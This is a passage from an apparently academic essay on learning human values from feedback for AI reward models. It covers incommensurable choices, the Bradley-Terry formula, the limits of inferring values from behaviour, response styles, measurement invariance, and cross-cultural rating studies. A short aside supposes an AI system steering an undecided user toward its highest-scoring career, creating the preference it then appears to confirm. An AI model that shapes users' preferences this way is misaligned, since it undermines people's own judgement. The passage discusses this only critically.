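3. If F and S were equal, anything better than F would be better than S, so he would have to prefer F+ to S.
4. He still prefers neither, so F and S were not equal.

Philosophers call such options incommensurable, though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that the word covers a jumble of loosely related ideas. Elsewhere she argues that such options may still be comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. This dispute hardly affects a reward model, which gives each option a single number and so can only score one higher than the other or both the same.

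A more serious objection to the test is that one option is better and the student just can't tell which. Wang says only a minority of philosophers hold this view, and he replies that the choice would still be hard even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. If Wang is right, no correct score exists, but if the minority is right, one does exist and feedback is only a poor way to find it.

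The test shows how the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns raters' choices into scores, can mispredict those choices. In the example of the dying father, let A+ be answer A with an added sentence on how to explain the failure clearly. A rater might pick A+ over A 90% of the time because the sentence is plainly useful, yet split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B, because she remains torn between candour and kindness. The even split between A and B gives them equal scores, and the 90% preference puts A+ above A by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The formula then predicts that she will pick A+ over B 90% of the time, but she does so only 50% of the time.

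No three scores can reproduce her choices. If the developers have equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict that she would choose A+ over A 76% of the time, A+ over B 64% of the time and B over A 64% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks A+ above B and B above A, although she has no preference between B and either of the others. Collecting more of her choices would make the developers more certain of this wrong ranking without correcting it.

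Real data would rarely be this neat, and a choice between two options reveals little about the reason for it. If Wang picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, he may prefer it, he may have picked arbitrarily, or he may have found the choice hard and then talked himself into a preference. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Developers could add an "incommensurable" button, but Wang doubts that ordinary raters could reliably distinguish this from being indifferent or unsure.

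### Should preferences be the target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build a wider criticism on this. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may have what they call a preferential gap, and they cite experiments in which people show incomplete preferences. They also argue that preferences leave out too much to describe anyone's values, because people first judge options by richer ideas such as helpfulness, beauty or loyalty, then weigh those judgements against one another as far as they can, and only then choose. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that without a record of this reasoning, nobody can tell a person who has changed her mind for the better from one whose tastes have merely drifted.

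An AI system that ranks careers for a user with no settled preference among them may also reliably steer him towards whichever has the highest score. The system would then have produced his preference, and his recorded choices would seem to confirm that the score was right.

Defenders of complete preferences answer with the money pump argument. Suppose a woman prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. She owns A+. A trader offers her B for it, and she accepts, since she does not prefer A+ to B. He then offers her A for B, and she accepts again. She now has A, which she likes less than the A+ she started with, and the trader can charge her for swapping back and begin again. On this view, rationality requires complete preferences, so an AI system may as well supply the missing ones.

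Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on recent work in decision theory to show that she can avoid the money pump by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Having given up A+, she refuses A. This rule makes her choices depend on her history, which some decision theorists dislike, but it removes the argument that she must lose money. Incomplete preferences therefore need not be a defect that a machine should correct.

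Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scores in some cases, because people are usually willing to trade values off in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework. Much of what raters judge is like this. The problem arises when developers use one score for an assistant that advises people on everything.

A more practical reply is that a system has to act, so it needs some ranking. Wang describes how a self-driving car chooses its path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and he says nobody claims they are a considered moral judgement. A car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. The need to act is a good reason to use a score in running a car, but not to think the score describes what people value. The car could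 also choose at random whenever neither option was better, and it would keep moving just as well.

A chatbot can avoid the problem in another way, because its reward model scores answers and not the user's options. An answer that explains why the student's choice is hard and leaves it to him could score highest. Wang concedes that language models can consider several objectives and call a choice hard, but objects that developers already fixed the trade-offs when they built the reward model. Scoring answers avoids the problem when the user needs an even-handed answer, but not when any wording must favour one value, as when a patient asks how long she has to live and a full answer will distress her.

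Both sides have proposed replacements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant. Wang objects that these standards can conflict too, since a good doctor should be both candid and compassionate. He also worries that experts would end up writing the standards, which would be less democratic than learning from many ordinary choices. He suggests keeping several reward models with slightly different weights and treating one answer as better than another only when all the models agree. The table applies this rule to the three answers about the dying father, using models that divide the weight differently between candour and kindness.

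| Answer | Candour | Kindness | Score, candour weight 0.4 | Score, candour weight 0.5 | Score, candour weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

With the middle weights alone, A and B tie, so the small improvement makes A+ the winner. A+ beats A under all three sets of weights, but the sets still differ on whether A+ or B scores higher, which matches the torn rater. A large improvement would still settle the choice, since A would beat B under all three sets if it had 10 for candour and 4 for kindness.

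Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. Somebody would also have to choose the range of weights. With a range from 0.49 to 0.51, nearly every comparison has a clear winner. With a range from 0 to 1, an answer wins only if it is at least as good on both values. Using a range replaces the problem of finding the right weight with that of finding the right range, but it at least makes the uncertainty visible.

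### How many answers will people accept?

All this would matter little if raters nearly always found one answer clearly best. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Malaysia, a country with large Malay, Chinese and Indian populations and many indigenous peoples. The researchers used discussions on Malaysian websites to generate questions about matters such as religion, language, work and government, and had three AI models each write an answer. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason, rather than picking a winner. They could accept all three or none.

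In 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three participants accepted each of two or more answers. For these prompts, keeping only the most accepted answer would have discarded at least one other with majority support. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life. Two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and office habits, which would have been dropped. Individual participants also accepted more than one answer in 225 of the 321 cases in which one person judged one prompt.

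Chua and colleagues illustrate their argument with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Training towards "1957" alone would suppress a date that matters a great deal in Sabah and Sarawak. This is a good example of a lost perspective but a weak example of conflicting values, because a chatbot can give both dates and explain them, whereas Sartre's student had to choose between going and staying.

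The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support follows almost entirely from how readily participants said yes. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given a figure of about 80%. The instructions told them that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more. Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted more answers were accepting less popular ones and found no sign of it, but 20 people are too few to settle the point. The written reasons are better evidence that participants had grounds for accepting the answers that would have been dropped.

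People can also accept two answers and still rank them, just as someone may be content with either of two restaurants but firmly prefer one. The study shows that a forced choice hides how much people would tolerate, which supports Bigman and Gray's finding that people often treat groups equally when the question allows it. But it does not show that the answers were incommensurable.

Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. Their procedure keeps only the top answer to each prompt, and for 44 of the 107 prompts an arbitrary rule broke a tie for first place. A reward model scores every answer and could give two widely accepted ones similarly high scores. They did not test how often a chatbot would still give the second answer after being trained towards higher scores. The sample was also narrow. Of the 20 participants, 15 were women and 15 had a university degree, and Chua and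 colleagues do not claim that the sample represents Malaysia.

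## Telling different values from different ways of answering

A developer who replaced the single score with several would still have to infer them from raters' answers. Each answer depends on both what the rater values and how she turns those values into an answer, but the developer sees only the answer. A rater may mark response B as better because she thinks it is, because she skimmed response A, or because she took "harmless" to mean "polite". This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether any amount of data could determine a single set of values.

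### Why simplicity does not separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knew everything a person would ever do still could not work out what she values. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner, which is the rule, with all her biases and mistakes, that turns those numbers into behaviour. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what she does.

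Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they usually prefer the simplest one. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

1. The person values nothing and does what she does regardless.
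2. She is perfectly rational and values exactly whatever she does.
3. She always does the worst thing by her own standards and hates whatever she does.

Some explanations of a woman's behaviour need little more than a description of it. A sensible explanation might say that she wants to finish a report on time but underestimates how long it will take. This explanation is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is. Reversing both parts of it gives a woman who wants the opposite and plans in exactly the wrong way to get it. Her behaviour is the same, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

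A program's length depends on the computer language, so the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They offer only qualitative arguments for their conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but the reversed explanation does not depend on that conjecture.

People still manage to work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, which nobody can derive from observation alone. When a man burns his dinner, his neighbours assume he did not want it burnt. But people do not share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A developer who supplies the assumptions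 of one culture may therefore misread raters from another.

### One choice rate, three explanations

The Bradley-Terry formula already contains normative assumptions. It takes for granted that raters tend to choose what they think better, and that they all do so equally consistently. Writing the consistency as a separate number makes the second assumption visible:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−c × (r(A) − r(B)))]

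Here c is the rater's consistency, or how closely her choices follow her values. The standard formula sets c to 1 for everyone. Her choices depend only on the product of c and the gap between the scores, so different combinations of the two could explain why she picks A 73% of the time.

| Value gap between A and B | Consistency | Product | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
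| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

In the last row, the rater thinks B is better but reliably picks the answer she thinks is worse. Developers can reasonably rule this out for most raters, but not all. For example, 1 is the best mark in German schools, so a rater educated there might give a 1 to an answer she admires.

The first two rows rank A and B in the same order, so confusing them does little harm when there is one group of raters, but it matters when there are two. Suppose that the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group 62%. A learner that sets consistency to 1 for everybody estimates a gap of 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which makes the second group appear to care half as much. But the second group may care just as much and misjudge the answers more often, perhaps because it is reading them in a foreign language. A gap of 1 with a consistency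 of 0.5 would also lead it to choose A 62% of the time.

If the second group's preferences were weaker by the same factor every time, more comparisons would not show whether the groups differ in values or only in how consistently they answer. More comparisons would help if the second group preferred B, or had some stronger preferences and some weaker ones, because a difference in consistency alone could not explain those results. The Moral Machine experiment found such an uneven pattern in its Southern cluster, which had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for humans over pets. Even an uneven pattern may come from something other than values, such as groups understanding a question differently, choosing from poor options or answering under pressure.

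### How people use rating scales

Developers also collect ratings, such as how harmful an answer is on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings add another source of confusion, response style, which is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on what the person is judging. In *Response style differences in cross-national research*, Harzing, Brown and colleagues (2012) studied the habits of choosing the middle and the ends of a scale, and note that such habits vary across countries and individuals. Another common habit, acquiescence, is to agree or give high ratings whatever the question.

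*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measured these habits in Japan, Argentina and Italy. Each participant gave 36 ratings of how well pieces of AI-generated music matched descriptions. Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69, against 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They chose an end of the scale for 26% of their ratings, compared with nearly half in the other two groups. The researchers then expressed each rating relative to the participant's own average and spread. Setting aside the other factors, country accounted for about 7% of the variation in the raw ratings, but less than 0.1% after this correction. The correction hardly changed the differences in which descriptions people matched to the music.

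That result suggests that much of the gap between countries came from how people used the scale. But the correction is based on that assumption, so it can't prove it. If Japanese participants really heard a closer match in nearly every piece, their averages would also have been higher, and the correction would have removed a real difference.

Attempts to predict response styles from culture have had mixed results. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* found extreme answers most common among people who see themselves as self-reliant and in cultures that favour self-reliance. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites the opposite tendency, with more extreme answers in more collectivist settings. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) found that national differences in style change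 with the format of the question, so a developer's correction for one questionnaire may be wrong for another. Styles also vary within a country. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that older, poorer and less educated Americans tend to agree more with questionnaire statements, whatever their content, and warns that researchers can mistake differences in style between ethnic groups for differences in health.

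In an invented example, two groups of 100 people rate how offensive a chatbot's reply is. In each group, 30 people find it offensive and 70 do not. People in the first group use the ends of the scale and people in the second avoid them, so the groups' ratings differ even though the groups agree.

| Group | Rating from the 30 offended people | Rating from the other 70 | Share who gave a 5 | Average rating |
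|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 30% | 2.2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0% | 2.6 |

The second group appears to have no objections if the developer counts only ratings of 5, but appears to be the more offended group if the developer compares averages. Lowering the cut-off to 4 gives the right answer here only because the table shows what a 4 means to the second group. With real ratings, a 4 could come from someone who is outraged but restrained, or from someone who is mildly annoyed.

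Comparisons avoid much of this problem, which is a good argument for the standard method. A rater who never uses the ends of a scale can still say that A is worse than B, and one who gives everything high marks still has to choose. But a comparison does not record whether the rater finds both answers offensive or neither. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) warns that response styles enter the preference data used to train and evaluate models. Response styles also affect comparisons when developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer.

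### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Response styles can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, describe a related problem, the reference-group effect, which can hide real differences because people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A man of 5 ft 9 in may feel tall in a country where men average 5 ft 8 in, while a man of 5 ft 11 in may feel short where the average is 6 ft. If both rate their height from "short" to "tall", the shorter man will give the higher rating.

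Heine and colleagues tested this on the common belief that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning they put more weight on the group and less on personal independence. Only 42 of 76 comparisons from earlier surveys went in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. They then showed 14 academic specialists on Japan the 23 statements of a standard questionnaire. For every statement, most specialists expected the difference that the common belief predicts.

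In Heine and colleagues' next study, 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada completed the questionnaire. The usual wording gave only weak support for the expected difference. The difference was large and in the expected direction when participants compared themselves with people in the other country, but it reversed when they compared themselves with their own compatriots.

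These participants may only have been repeating stereotypes, so a further study did not mention comparison groups. It pooled questionnaires from 1,280 Canadian and 551 Japanese participants. Canadians of European and Asian descent differed as the common belief predicts, and so did Japanese people who had and had not spent time in the West. The Canadians and Japanese overall did not differ in the predicted way, although one would expect a larger difference between the two countries than within them. People in the same country presumably have similar neighbours in mind when they answer, which would explain this result.

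*What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* found that behaviour expected to go with conscientiousness correlated strongly with a country's reputation for conscientiousness, but not with how conscientious its people said they were.

Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute that the problem is general. They used three large international datasets in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher, whereas average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth if people compared themselves only with their neighbours. They conclude that most respondents across countries understand the points on a scale in the same way.

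This shows that comparison with neighbours does not hide every difference between societies, but Heine and colleagues had not claimed that it did. The correlation also does not show how much larger the differences would have been without the effect. Wealth is easier to compare across borders than independence or respect for elders. If two societies both want a chatbot to be "fairly deferential", a developer may record the same value for both even though one means far more deference by it.

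### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Survey researchers have formal tests for some of these problems. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The tests treat each answer as a starting level plus a multiple of the underlying attitude:

answer = a + b × attitude + error

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and a is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes three levels of invariance.

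| Level | What the groups share | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions go together | Too little for either comparison below |
| Metric | The same b for each question | Relationships, such as whether older people score higher |
| Scalar | The same a and b for each question | Average scores |

Suppose people in one country agree with every statement half a point more strongly than people in another country who hold the same attitudes. The intercept a then differs between the countries, and comparing averages would give a false difference of half a point. Researchers could still ask whether younger people favour equality more than older people within each country, because the extra half point applies to everyone there.

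Scales that measure values often fail tests for the higher levels of invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) notes that many researchers had considered full invariance across large international surveys unrealistic, and that studies often failed to establish it. *Differences in Gender Norms Between Countries* (Weziak-Bialowolska, 2014) concludes that the concept of gender equality, as measured by the World Values Survey, was not comparable across all the countries, particularly between Western Europe and Central and Eastern Europe. A ranking of these countries by support for gender equality would therefore partly reflect differences in how people interpreted the questions.

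*The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales* tested a measure of people's experiences of lacking water on 4,928 respondents in Australia, the United States, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda, and the results supported comparing scores across these countries. People in different countries probably understand questions about going without water more similarly than questions about equality. If so, ratings of whether a chatbot answered a question may be easier to compare across countries than ratings of whether it was respectful.

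Some researchers accept partial invariance, in which only some of the questions work the same way everywhere. Others adjust the averages statistically, or compare only groups of countries where the scale works the same way, as *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* did for questions about mood. All these approaches still need a few questions that mean the same thing everywhere.

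### Remedies and their costs

Developers can apply the same idea to feedback by using anchoring examples, which are items whose worth they think they already know. For example, a developer asks the two groups that chose A 73% and 62% of the time to compare a clear answer with the same answer containing a garbled paragraph, and assumes that everyone dislikes garbled text equally. The first group picks the clear answer 88% of the time, which implies that its consistency multiplied by its gap is 2. The second picks it 73% of the time, which implies a product of 1. If the first group's consistency is 1, the second's must be 0.5. The second group's 62% for A then corresponds to a gap of 1, the same as the first group's.

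The correction depends on the assumption that both groups mind garbled text equally. If the second group minds it less, the correction exaggerates how much that group cares about everything else. Anchors are therefore most reliable on matters where people rarely disagree, and less reliable on politeness, religion or sex, where developers most need to separate values from habits of answering.

A more ambitious remedy is to learn how each person or group answers instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted or overconfident, and some also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, used it to infer what the agent wanted, and measured how much reward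 a perfect planner would collect by acting on that inference.

| What the learner assumed | Share of the possible reward, averaged over all agents |
|---|---|
| The agent always plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent plans well with random error | 80% |
| Nothing about its planning, but its rewards on some tasks are known | 90% |
| It plans nearly perfectly, with adjustments learned from its behaviour | 86% |
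| Nothing about its planning or its rewards | 3% |

In the last row, learning failed almost completely with no starting assumption, which is a practical counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The known rewards in the third row serve the same purpose as anchoring examples.

Learning how the agent plans also had a drawback, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. When the agent did plan perfectly, an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning earned 98% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned about 87%. The exact calculation also did well with most of the biased agents, but it earned less than 10% with two of the agents that acted with random error. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning everything and relying on what researchers already know about human biases. They tested only simulated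 agents, and their method assumes that a person has the same biases across similar tasks. Reynolds and colleagues' work on question formats is a reason to doubt that assumption for raters.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, small errors in the assumed model of a person lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards, and improving the model always improves the result. Simulations with several kinds of bias supported this. A developer might therefore benefit from correcting for how each group answers, as long as the correction is roughly right.

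Raters can also explain their choices, which provides evidence that a comparison alone does not. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a comparison omits the rater's reason, how strongly she feels, and whether she is judging for herself or for the public good. It also gives her no way to ask for something that neither answer contains. They analysed 1,500 written descriptions of how an AI system should behave, from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the descriptions, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter.

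People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. If a reply about a disputed drug cites the official guidance and leaves out the dissenters, the first two groups might be satisfied and the third might call it dishonest. They would choose differently, although all three would say they wanted the truth. Many people also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone might want a chatbot to avoid swearing unless a user asks for it, but they cannot express that rule by choosing once between an answer with swearing and one without.

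Reasons are also hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people sort a tenth of the descriptions into categories of value. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions averaged 40 words and probably recorded whatever came to mind first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also see chatbots still inventing facts as a sign that current methods fail to identify people's preferences. That inference is weaker, because developers may know that people want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

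### When is disagreement noise?

Researchers traditionally collected several labels for each item, kept the most common one and treated the rest as mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that this confuses annotation errors with human label variation. Annotation errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. Human label variation comes from real ambiguity or differences in judgement, and better training should not remove it. Xu et al. cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

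Xu and colleagues go further and say that datasets should preserve variation as an end in itself. This is a moral position about respect for different people, which evidence about the causes of disagreement cannot establish. But developers do not have to accept it to follow the researchers' most practical advice, which is to publish each rater's labels instead of only the average or the majority choice. The individual labels cannot be recovered from either.

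Individual labels help developers sort disagreements by cause. When raters disagree, developers can ask them the same question a week later. A rater who changes her answer was probably careless or undecided, but if the raters all repeat their answers, the disagreement is stable. Anchoring examples then help show whether the raters use the scale differently, and their reasons help show whether they understood the question differently. Any disagreement that these checks don't explain is the best evidence of a difference in values. No test is conclusive, since a rater who misunderstands the instructions will usually misunderstand them again.

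The number of raters an item needs depends on whether developers treat disagreement as noise. Developers who want only a reliable average can calculate the number with the Spearman-Brown formula. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated drawings, aims for a reliability of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the variation in average ratings comes from the drawings rather than the raters. That target requires 3 × (1 − q) / q raters, rounded up, where q is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawings.

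| Correlation between two raters | Raters needed per item |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.39 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 27 |

The value of 0.39 comes from existing human creativity ratings of more than 11,000 drawings. This formula treats all disagreement as noise. If half the population loves a drawing and half hates it, adding raters only gives a more precise average, which matches nobody's opinion.

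To detect such a split, developers need more raters. Suppose that 70% of a group approves of an answer and 30% objects. If five of them rate it, there is a 17% chance that all five agree, which makes the answer look uncontroversial, and a 16% chance that most object. With ten raters, the chance that everyone agrees falls to about 3%. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, ran simulations based on five real datasets. It also found that the usual three to five raters were often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

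With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items, and the best balance depends on the purpose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons of two models more reproducible.

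Response styles further increase the number of raters needed, because a rater brings the same habits to every item, so her ratings are not independent evidence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated evaluations with and without tracking each rater's behaviour across items. For a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per item on one measure of error was 40 without tracking and 100 with it.

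Studying groups separately multiplies the number of judgements needed. A developer who wanted ten raters from each of 20 groups would need 200 judgements per prompt. If InstructGPT's raters ranked the answers to each of their roughly 33,000 prompts once, the same number of rankings would cover only about 165 prompts at 200 per prompt.

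## Cultural differences in feedback

A developer who wants ten raters from each of 20 groups first has to decide what the groups are. Large studies of culture and AI feedback mostly use countries, because recruiters can easily find out where people live. But a country is only a stand-in for a culture, and sometimes a poor one.

### What counts as a culture

Here, a culture is a set of norms, values and ways of interpreting things that people learn through long participation in a community. Its members need not agree with all of it. A woman who thinks that grown children owe their parents no obedience may still know that her neighbours expect it of her. *Whose Norms?* (2026) presented social situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and separately recorded what each person would choose and what they thought the norm required. Someone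 rating a chatbot's advice could be reporting either their own preference or the perceived norm, unless the instructions specify which.

Researchers usually have only recorded categories such as country, language or ethnicity to indicate culture, and each can be unreliable.

Country, language and ethnicity are all imperfect ways to group people by culture. Within Malaysia, people in Sabah and Sarawak may give a different date for the nation's independence than people in Kuala Lumpur. Fluent readers of the same language can also judge the same words differently. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate the same English comments for offensiveness. All of them said they read and wrote English well, but in most regions people agreed with one another more than with people elsewhere. Ethnicity is hard to use in France and Italy, where official figures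 on it are limited or don't exist. For a large dataset, Meta researchers had to sort French raters into immigrants and non-immigrants, which gives a Belgian and a Vietnamese immigrant the same label.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) recruits people by their ties to a community instead. Participants have to show that they have long experience of the community, know it well and feel they belong to it. The researchers recruit more than 150 people from each community, spread across ages, genders, regions and ethnicities, and keep each person's judgements separate rather than merging them into one profile. Recruiting this way is closer to what "culture" means, but it may make a community look more united than it is, because people who have drifted away from the community or disagree with it are less likely to pass the screening.

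### Judging the same comments in eight regions

The simplest way to look for cultural differences is to ask people from different cultures to judge the same items. Davani and colleagues collected 4,554 English social media comments and recruited 4,309 people from eight regions, with two to four countries in each. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own.

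The researchers compared how well people agreed with others in their own region and with people in other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else, while people in Sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 and 0.10. Agreement was reliably higher within the region than across regions for six of the eight regions. The exceptions were the Indian region and the Sinosphere, which includes China, where people agreed with their own region about as little as with the rest of the world.

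Region made only a small difference to how much people agreed. Even within a region, people agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Half of the comments had divided raters in earlier research, which lowers agreement overall but doesn't explain why living in the same region raised it so little.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity, and the researchers sorted them into six clusters with similar answers. Shared moral values sometimes predicted agreement better than shared geography and sometimes worse. Members of one cluster agreed with each other more than people in any region did, with an agreement of 0.18, while members of another agreed less with each other than with outsiders. The cluster that endorsed every moral value most strongly came mainly from the Indian region, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, but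 this pattern could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender identity or a sexual orientation. A majority of raters found a comment complaining about transgender athletes and feminism offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the Indian region, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa or Western Europe. Raters in the Arab countries and North America may have objected for opposite reasons, some to the subject and others to the hostility, but the ratings don't include reasons.

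Each comment had on average fewer than five raters per region, and sometimes only three, which is too few to show reliably what most people in a region think. The overall pattern across thousands of comments is much more reliable than the regional majority on any one comment.

Davani and colleagues let people answer "I don't understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. North Americans are unlikely to have understood English comments less well, so they may have been more willing to admit confusion, or more confident that a confusing comment was the writer's fault. The researchers removed these answers before the rest of their analysis, but some of the remaining ratings may be guesses by people who didn't admit confusion, and such guesses may be more common in some regions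 than others.

They also chose categories that people recognise everywhere, such as age and region, and did not ask about caste. Two Indian raters from different castes could disagree sharply over a comment about marriage, and the data would not show that their castes differed.

### Letting people choose the subject

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback from people who brought their own questions to chatbots. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The participants included 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, in samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the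 sample.

Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the resulting score, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. A participant code links each rating to that person's profile.

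Background had some influence on what people talked about. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, and older people talked more about elections and travel. The researchers tested for many such links, controlling for conversation type, and 11% of the tests were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people of different backgrounds also asked the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, "Does God exist?" People still rated answers differently when their questions were nearly identical, so the choice of topic did not fully explain the differences in ratings.

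Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by turning each person's ratings into wins and losses, which avoids most of the bias from response styles. The ranking depended on both the subject and the participants. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, LLaMA-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa.

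Some of this movement in the rankings is probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored nearly the same, and different ones led in different draws. A model's rank in a regional group of similar size could therefore shift by several places without any cultural difference. Participants also marked down refusals and, less severely, reminders that the model was an AI without opinions, but stylistic features like these explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

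The PRISM researchers then tested how well a model chosen by one group suits other people. They drew samples of American participants and had each sample choose the model it rated highest on average. Small samples picked poor models more often. A sample of 100 white participants tended to pick models that the whole population liked slightly better than those picked by a representative sample of 100, but non-white participants were worse off with them. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white sample.

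No model was the first choice of most people. An American participant shown the most popular model alongside three randomly selected others would choose it 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose at random.

PRISM's participants were born in many different countries, but the sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English and does paid tasks online. A Mexican and a Texan who both do this work in English may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. PRISM may therefore understate the differences between cultures.

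### What 15,000 people chose

PRISM participants could choose only among answers that existing models wrote. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, suspected that those answers were too similar. They tested this by writing a wider range of answers and comparing people's choices with what models produce by default.

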